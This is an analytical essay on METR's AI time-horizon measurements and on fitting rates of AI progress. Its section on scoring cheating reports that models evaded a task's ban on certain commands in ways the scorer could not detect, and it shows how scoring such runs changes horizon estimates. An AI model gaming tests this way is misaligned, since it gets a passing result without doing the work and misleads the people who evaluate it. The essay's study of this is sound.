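In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler explanation of how reliability falls with task length: an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work then has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

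This model needs only one number per agent, while METR's curve needs two. This model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The two models' predictions differ most for very high success rates and very long tasks.

| | METR's curve (a = 4.2, b = 0.6) | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 128 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
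| 90% horizon | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 38 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| Chance of success on a 512-minute task | 23% | 6% |

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others, but he compared them by eye and called for a formal test. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord had predicted a third and considered this close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which suggests a somewhat larger gap than Ord predicted.

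If Ord is right and the trend continues, AI systems will become highly reliable at tasks of a given length within a few years of reaching a 50% success rate on them. He estimated that, with a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of four months, the lag would be about two years. METR's curve, with the b in the example, gives a lag of about two and a half years.

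Ord attributes the pattern to long tasks having many steps that must all succeed, and to agents being bad at recovering from mistakes. People in METR's tests did better on long tasks than a constant chance of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would predict about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of those. Perhaps they were better than agents at correcting their mistakes. But a group of people with different abilities would produce the same result even if each person had a constant chance of failure, because those who succeed at the longest tasks are mostly the strongest.

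### Failing the same tasks every time

A model's 50% success rate falls between solving every task half the time and always solving half of the tasks but never the others. According to METR, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

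Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured this for METR's whole suite. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, and their reanalysis of October 2026 covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models. When a model made several attempts at the same task, all of them had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the standard curve would predict about 60%. (The prediction is that high because most tasks are either far too easy or far too hard for any given model.)

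Human working time therefore misses much of what makes a task hard for a particular model. This is also a problem for the simplest version of Ord's theory, in which every minute of work carries the same risk of failure. Ord allowed for this in a footnote, suggesting that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others.

Repeatable failures help users somewhat, because someone who gives a model the same kind of task every week can learn whether the model can do it. Marcus's complaint about reliability also applies less to tasks the model always solves. But trying again helps less than it would if failures were random. Repeated runs also provide less evidence than independent ones. If the results of runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, METR would learn about as much from six runs as from 1.7 independent ones.

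### Whose working time

The people METR pays to do its tasks know the field but not the particular project. To see how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. For example, one bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

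The AI models did as well as METR's curve predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicted from the maintainers' times. A horizon of 128 minutes for a contractor might therefore be 7 to 26 minutes for someone who knows the software well. For this reason, METR compares a two-hour horizon to the work of a new employee or a freelancer.

If maintainers were faster by the same factor on every task, using their times would shorten every horizon but leave the rate of growth unchanged. Errors that vary with task length do change the rate. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, they had to rely on other people's estimates of how long the programming tasks would take. For the easiest tasks, those estimates were shorter than the times contractors needed. This made the weaker models' horizons look too short, and so probably exaggerated how much horizons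 had grown.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's own suite also relies on expert estimates for 29% of its 228 tasks, because METR had no valid human times for them. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR timed people on only 5 of 31. If experts overestimate the times for those long tasks by 50%, the newest models' horizons could be up to 50% too long, which would add about two months of apparent progress at a four-month doubling time. Such an error would matter little over six years, but within a single year it could make progress seem to speed up or hide a real acceleration. Kwa's note credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

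METR's method may also cause an error in the opposite direction, because it leaves out failed attempts when calculating a task's length. Someone who worked for eight hours without success doesn't raise the average. On many long tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated the length of these tasks, and as a result the pace of improvement.

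The choice of tasks can matter more than any of these errors. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimates for several models changed considerably.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
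| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the original suite and 61 times as long on the new one. METR also changed its testing software, but found that this explained relatively little of the difference. It thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and considers them an improvement overall. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, so observers shouldn't read too much into a single model's position.

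### Where longer tasks are not harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using a flexible curve that can't go down but can be steep in some places and flat in others. All 26 AI models share the same curve. In their fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, so a 20-minute task can be unusually hard for its length, and related tasks can be unusually easy or hard together.

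The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An invented example shows how much the flat part could matter. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by only 0.3 between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 0.6 with each doubling after that. If an AI model with a 2-minute horizon improves in ability by 0.3, its horizon rises to 30 minutes. If its ability grows by another 0.3, its horizon rises only to about 42 minutes. Someone who measured progress by multiples of the horizon would see a 15-fold increase and then a 1.4-fold increase, even though ability grew by the same amount both times.

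To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups at a time, and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their versions predicted better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4o. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the estimates for the GPT-4 period more than the latest ones.

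Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without necessarily making it harder for an AI model. This may be part of the reason for the flat stretch, but it is only a conjecture, and the flat stretch could also come from the particular tasks METR chose.

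Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. The resulting curve was almost the same as METR's, though they note that this wasn't guaranteed. After they adjusted the units, the ability estimates explained 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale). METR's straight line averages over the whole suite, so the flat stretch hardly affects it. As a result, the line tracks ability better than it tracks the lengths of tasks that models can do.

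This leaves METR's picture of steady exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute, largely intact. But it casts doubt on the label in minutes, at least for models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. Readers can treat equal distances on METR's chart as roughly equal gains in ability on these tasks, but a model placed at 10 minutes may not fail most 20-minute tasks.

### Human time outside software

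Marcus's other main objection is that the chart covers only software tasks. He notes that a model with a 16-hour horizon on those tasks may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

Human time still works as a measure in some other fields, but the horizons can differ from those in software. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what they saw. Kwa's note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The software horizon therefore may not apply to other fields, but researchers can still track each field separately.

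Sometimes human time doesn't predict AI success at all, which is a more serious problem. Nguyen and Fithian recount that the correlation between the two was low on METR's tasks testing whether a model understands a video, and that METR itself doubted whether a time horizon was a sound measure there. An MIT study of workplace tasks later found a weak relationship across a wide range of jobs. OpenAI had also noticed that the price of a freelance programming task, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, didn't correlate with a model's success on it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

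The formula still gives an answer in such cases, but the answer means very little. If b is only 0.05, success barely depends on task length, and a model's 50% horizon triples when its success rate rises from 49% to 51% on tasks of every length. Before using a time horizon in a new field, it is worth checking that models fail long tasks more often than short ones.

### Why long horizons are so uncertain

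METR can measure a horizon well only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Suppose those five tasks are all about the same length and a model solves three of them. If it solved one more, its 50% horizon, estimated from these five tasks alone with b = 0.6, would be about three times as long. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, which makes the estimate more stable. Even so, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

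The published intervals have widened as models have approached this ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, with an estimate of about 12 hours after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the suite nearly saturated. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

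Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, and much of the error would cancel in a comparison. This helps less when a new model solves nearly every task, because the suite then has too few hard tasks to measure how far the model's ability extends.

Saturation makes progress look slower on an ordinary benchmark, but a time horizon has no maximum. The fitted curve can put a model's horizon well beyond the longest task in the suite, so when a model passes nearly every task, noise can make progress look either faster or slower. Marcus is right that there is more room to measure progress at 80% success. In the example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours,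 where the suite has far more tasks. Fitting the 80% line separately would make better use of those tasks.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. With the usual four attempts per task, 30 such tasks would cost close to a million dollars. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who can take a month off from their jobs.

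A time horizon is also harder to interpret when the tasks are very long. Most months-long projects involve working with other people, but METR's older tasks don't include any exchanges with a colleague or manager. Kwa asks whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. He says it's impossible to tell from the suite because it has no tasks of that kind.

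### Scoring a model that cheats

A model cheats on a test when it gets a passing result without doing the work the task requires. For example, one of METR's tasks forbids certain programming commands, and some models have used them indirectly, in ways the scoring software can't detect. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the scores.

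The reviewers still need a rule for scoring runs in which they find cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of 30 hours each. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The success rate is 30% if METR counts the four cheating runs as failures, 50% if it leaves them out, and 70% if it counts them as successes. If b = 0.6 and the estimate uses only these tasks, the model's 50% horizon is about 11, 30 or 80 hours, respectively.

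In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider them robust. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. The highest is also nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends heavily on extending the fitted curve far beyond the data.

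None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheated result as a failure suits someone who needs the work done, because the result is useless to them. But the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had existed, in which case the score understates its ability. Leaving the cheated runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

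Estimates of pace also depend on whether newer models cheat more than older ones. If they do, counting cheating as success exaggerates progress, and counting it as failure can hide some. Using the same rule for every model does not remove this problem, so it helps to see the estimates under several rules, along with the share of runs that involved cheating.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated assessment adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some that are more open-ended. Models remained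 weaker at work that requires judgement than at programming.

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from a report in The Information. A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite, so measuring such a horizon properly required the longer tasks.

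Calculating a rate of progress from the new figure requires results for older models on the same new tasks. A comparison of Astra's one-week horizon with the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos in May would reflect changes in both the models and the test. The previous change of test suite was smaller, but it still shifted individual models' horizons by between −57% and +55%.

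## Fitting a rate of progress and its uncertainty

A set of time horizons becomes a rate of progress once every model also has a date. The usual method is to plot the base-2 logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fit a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. On this scale a gain of 1 is a doubling, so if the line rises by s a day, the doubling time is 1/s days. The growth over a year is:

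yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

A doubling time of a year gives a yearly growth factor of 2, and one of half a year gives a factor of 4. When doubling times are short, small differences change the yearly factor a lot. Going from 120 days to 90 raises it from about 8 to about 17.

On this logarithmic scale, progress counts as accelerating only if the doubling time gets shorter. Epoch AI fits a line in points per year to the Epoch Capabilities Index without taking a logarithm, because equal gains in points already correspond to equal gains in log-odds.

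### From two models to a trend

In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings, in the 273 days between their releases. At that rate, the horizon doubles every 113 days and grows about ninefold per year.

Both horizons are uncertain, with METR's intervals running from 32 to 106 minutes for Sonnet and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus. Each doubling took about 60 days if the true values were 32 and 729, but about 400 days if they were 106 and 170. The horizon could therefore be growing by a factor of anywhere from 1.9 to 65 per year.

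That range is too wide, because the true value would fall near either end only if both estimates were badly wrong in opposite directions. If the two errors were independent and roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval would be about 72 to 259 days. But both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and much of the error cancels in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the interval would be 81 to 189 days. In its note on the method's limits, METR says only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", so the real correlation may be lower.

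Using more models helps more. Six of the models in METR's table each had a longer horizon than any listed model before them.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Doublings since the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| GPT-4 (updated) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.1 |
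| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.5 |

A least-squares line through these six points gives a doubling time of 137 days. METR's own fit for the period since 2023, which uses more models, gives 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 170 or 729 minutes, the doubling time from the six-point fit would change only to 146 or 126 days, while the one from the two-model comparison would change to 182 or 76 days.

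A longer period also makes the estimate steadier. METR's note says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The difference is 2.6 doublings, more than the gain from Sonnet to Opus, but it barely changes a slope fitted over six years.

### The start date

But a fit over the long period averages in years when progress may have been slower. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the period since 2019. METR's later table lists several doubling times, depending on where the data begin and which version of the task suite METR used.

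| Data from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly factor, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

(METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the figure of 196 days for the new suite uses their old horizons.)

People can make progress look fast by quoting the bottom row or slow by quoting the top one. As late as July 2026, Margondai and colleagues cited a doubling "roughly every seven months". *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same January update, reports that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Both figures describe METR's data reasonably, but the first is the average pace since 2019 and the second is the recent pace.

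A later start date better reflects the current rate if the trend has changed, but leaves fewer models to estimate it from. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points. A single model at the start of the period can also have a large effect. Among those six, dropping the first GPT-4 cuts the estimated doubling time from 137 to 112 days. The updated GPT-4 was hardly better than the first, so starting with the update removes eight months of almost no progress from the data.

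The choice of start date is most likely to mislead when analysts try several dates and report only the one that gives the most striking result. It's safer to choose the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, or to report the results for every date tried.

### Testing for a bend

If the doubling time gets shorter as the start date moves later, the trend may have bent upwards. But a line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the points, so we need to test whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would.

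Epoch AI ran such a test on its index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a new record, then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two straight lines that met at each date. The squared errors were smallest for a break on 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

To allow for the extra freedom, Epoch compared the two models on AIC and BIC, measures of fit that penalise each additional parameter. Lower values are better. The bend reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which Epoch converts into evidence of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. That is decent evidence from 17 points, but probably a little overstated, because searching 5,000 dates gives the bent line more chances to fit noise than an ordinary extra parameter would.

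When Epoch resampled the data, the bent line fit better than the straight one 90% of the time by AIC and about 80% by BIC. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. We can therefore be more confident that progress sped up than about when or by how much. The early scores are also very uncertain. GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, which is more than two years of progress at the slower rate.

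A better fit from a smooth curve would count against a break in April 2024, because progress would then have accelerated gradually and the date would mean little. Epoch acknowledged that it had not compared its bent line with smooth exponential growth.

An apparent acceleration may also reflect a single jump in level, with no lasting change in the rate. Suppose an index gains 8 points every year, plus a one-off 7 points when companies discover a new training method. Over the two years around the discovery it rises 23 points, or 11.5 a year, although its rate before and after the jump was 8. If the trend is fitted with two lines that have to meet at the break, part of such a jump can appear as a steeper slope.

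In April 2026, Epoch AI tested both possibilities by fitting eight kinds of curve, including several smooth ones, to four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, then checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. For the three measures that showed an acceleration, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models showed both a jump in ability and a rate of progress two to three times as high. However, several smooth accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. For the fourth measure, the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best.

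The most direct evidence against a lasting speed-up would be new models falling back towards the old, slower trend. By September 2026 that had not happened on Epoch's index, which had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Record-setting models and corrected scores

Trend lines for frontier progress usually include only models that beat all earlier ones, so that the many small, cheap models don't lower the line. But a model can set a record by chance, so record scores are slightly too high on average.

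The highest score can rise through luck alone as more models compete. Suppose every model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score among two equally able models will be about 1.1 points above their true ability on average, and the highest among ten will be about 3.1 points above it. If the number of such models grew from two to ten in a year, the best score would therefore seem to improve by about 2 points without any improvement in ability.

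More frequent releases can also make progress look faster by giving the recent period more weight in the fit. To check for this, Epoch repeated its April 2026 analysis with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with daily values filled in between records. Its broad conclusions did not change.

If a chart leaves out a record-setting model, the next one it includes can look like a sudden leap. METR warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured.

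Points already on the chart can move when the fitting method changes. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's curve of success against task length. METR says its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, making progress look faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

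A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to Opus 4.5, the doubling time would rise from 113 to 130 days in the two-model comparison, but only from 137 to 140 days in the six-model fit. The January table predates the correction, so all its doubling times are probably a little too short. An error that mainly affects the newest models changes a long trend little, but it can easily make progress appear to speed up at the end.

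METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the results, and most of them also lowered the newest models' time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on the corrected method. That falls to about 7 hours with only the tasks METR has kept private, and to about 7.6 hours after a rough adjustment for errors in the human working times. The adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. At a four-month doubling time, the drop from 12 to 7.6 hours equals about two and a half months of progress. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain and that these results mostly stay within the published intervals.

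As a check, METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on these easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its 50% point further out. Failing more easy tasks can therefore make a model's horizon look longer.

### Which date, and how large a budget

Most charts use release dates because those dates are public. If every company released its models three months after training them, plotting the end of training instead would move every point three months earlier and leave the slope unchanged. The slope changes if the delay changes, or if the chart mixes the two kinds of date.

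Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year, and the company releases its models three months after they finish training. It releases one model in January, and the successor finishes training that October but remains unreleased. The successor finished training 12 months after the first model did and scores 14 points higher. An analyst who measures from the first model's release to the date the successor finished training would count only nine months and calculate a rate of almost 19 points a year, which is a third too high.

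Unreleased models now matter to the argument about pace. METR's investigation of Anthropic included three that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the company's speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR reached 1.9 because it added data from newer, unreleased models. Without them, the estimate would fairly reflect what customers could use but would be out of date on what the company could build.

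Measurements also depend on how much computing the tester allows per attempt. METR limits the time and the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in its runs, and its staff check whether the model had enough. Suppose a model reaches a horizon of 60 minutes with a budget of $1 per task and 120 minutes with $10, while its successor reaches 240 minutes with $10. At the same $10 budget, the horizon doubled once, from 120 to 240 minutes. Comparing the old model at $1 with the new one at $10 shows two doublings, from 60 to 240 minutes, which halves the apparent doubling time.

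Keeping the budget fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, because a newer model may be able to make good use of money that an older one would waste. To account for this, METR has proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and people get the same improvement for the same cost. Below that budget, the AI system gives more improvement for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but they rest on a very uncertain estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

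### The argument over 2026

Few people now dispute that progress on benchmarks was faster after 2024 than before. In 2026, people disagree about whether the rate has risen again.

The apparent acceleration began with a few unusually strong models. Lee noted that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but he thought the acceleration might be a statistical artifact. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a jump of that size, set aside the possibility that it was an outlier, and explored what would happen if horizons doubled every month from then on, which would multiply them by 4,096 in a year. Todd warned against reading much into one model and added that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up.

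Two months is too short to tell whether growth has sped up. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the new trend is only 1.4 times the old one after two months, but 8 times after a year. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, so even a year of faster growth could be hard to see in a single model's time horizon.

The strongest evidence for a new acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The finding covers a year and several models, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which weakens one of Todd's explanations. The 1.9 figure comes from benchmarks. METR's overall judgement is that progress has been around twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards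 Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger thezvi considers the result unsurprising. He grants that the public models alone could suggest that Mythos was a one-time step and the rate otherwise stayed the same, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

Anthropic's rate can still differ from the industry's. Suppose the frontier moves at a constant 14 points a year, and a company that is 7 points behind catches up in a year. The company's own models gain 21 points that year, 1.5 times the frontier's gain, but the extra gain ends once it has caught up. Some of the 1.9 could come from catching up in this way.

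Naam accepts that AI is progressing incredibly quickly compared with other technologies and is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. These views are consistent, because steady exponential progress is enough to produce a model far better than last year's. He estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

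The same distinction limits some of Naam's own evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on real research tasks inside companies. Extending METR's chart with scores from Epoch's index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier of September 2026. That is 133 times the internal horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). If the benchmark horizon and OpenAI's internal horizon both doubled every four months, the ratio would stay at 133. OpenAI's internal horizon would be about 28 months behind but growing just as fast.

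Naam's evidence about the rate is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extended trend. If that slower growth continued, it would contradict a general acceleration, but the evidence covers only four months at one company. METR's result comes from another company, uses well-specified tasks, and rests on largely hidden evidence. Both could be right if progress has sped up more on the kind of task that benchmarks measure than on other tasks, or if Anthropic has moved ahead of its competitors, an objection Naam himself discusses.

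### How far ahead the line can go

A forecast based on a fitted rate becomes more uncertain the further ahead it reaches. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from there would take 5.0 doublings, and reaching one working year (about 2,000 hours) would take 8.6.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
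| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The three rates all come from the same METR table, but the dates they give differ by about a year and a half for the first target and two and a half years for the second. The dates also depend on the starting point. METR's note keeps 2030 as the date when the long-run trend reaches one month, two years later than the date in the top row, because Opus 4.5 was already well above that trend.

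Faisal's report that GPT-6 Astra reached a 40-hour time horizon, or one working week, by its release in September 2026 allows a rough check on the nearest part of the forecast. If the report is right, horizons doubled about every 97 days after Opus 4.5. This is close to the fastest row, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

All these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant, which matters more the further the line extends. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year after about 780 days instead of 1,120, and becomes infinite after 1,310 days. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after about 1,650 days. These cases are hard to distinguish with a few years of noisy data. METR points out that the AI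 Futures Project's forecasting model can put the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on the assumption about how the difficulty of each doubling changes.

METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because horizons have shown no slowdown and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The exponential's good fit so far is therefore no evidence against a ceiling.

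Factors outside the data can help forecasters decide how long to trust a fitted trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. At Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

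Epoch tested its curves on data up to 12 months ahead and chose six months as its main test, because the record was too short for much more. Forecasts over such periods at least have a track record. A forecast for 2030 depends mostly on whether the causes of recent progress will last, and the fit contains no information about that.

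## Comparing benchmark trends with real work

METR and Epoch AI calculate their growth rates from benchmark tasks, but most people want to know how fast AI is improving at actual work. If AI systems do worse at work than on benchmarks by the same factor every year, benchmark trends still show the right pace, and the only error in forecasts based on them is that they are too early. If that factor is growing, benchmark trends also overstate the pace.

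### How benchmark tasks differ from work

Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. For example, an AI system might have to repair one function, which is then checked by running tests. At a software company, the same repair might start with a vague complaint from a customer. Somebody has to find the cause, ask a colleague why the code works as it does, and decide whether a quick fix is good enough. The goal may change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good.

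Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its benchmark tasks and real work. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended tasks and value judgements. The AI system doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, and few tasks involve a scarce resource or penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

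Training may widen the gap between benchmark results and real work. Companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. This works best on tasks that software can score, which are also the tasks that benchmark builders prefer. METR says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones companies use for training, which is hard.

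Testing AI on actual work takes more time and relies on someone's judgement. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member gave AI agents three tasks from their job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that the staff member would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into the newsletter's publishing software but made up the footnotes.

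By then, GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The three failures show a gap in performance at the start of 2026, but someone would have to give newer models the same tasks to measure the pace of progress.

### A lower level or a slower slope

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, calls the shortfall a "messiness tax" in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. He is sure it significantly reduces the length of task that AI can handle, but he isn't convinced it affects the doubling time. The tax may multiply every time horizon by the same fraction. Barak says the question is still open because there have been few field experiments, and their results are mixed.

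A constant discount amounts to a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(discount factor)

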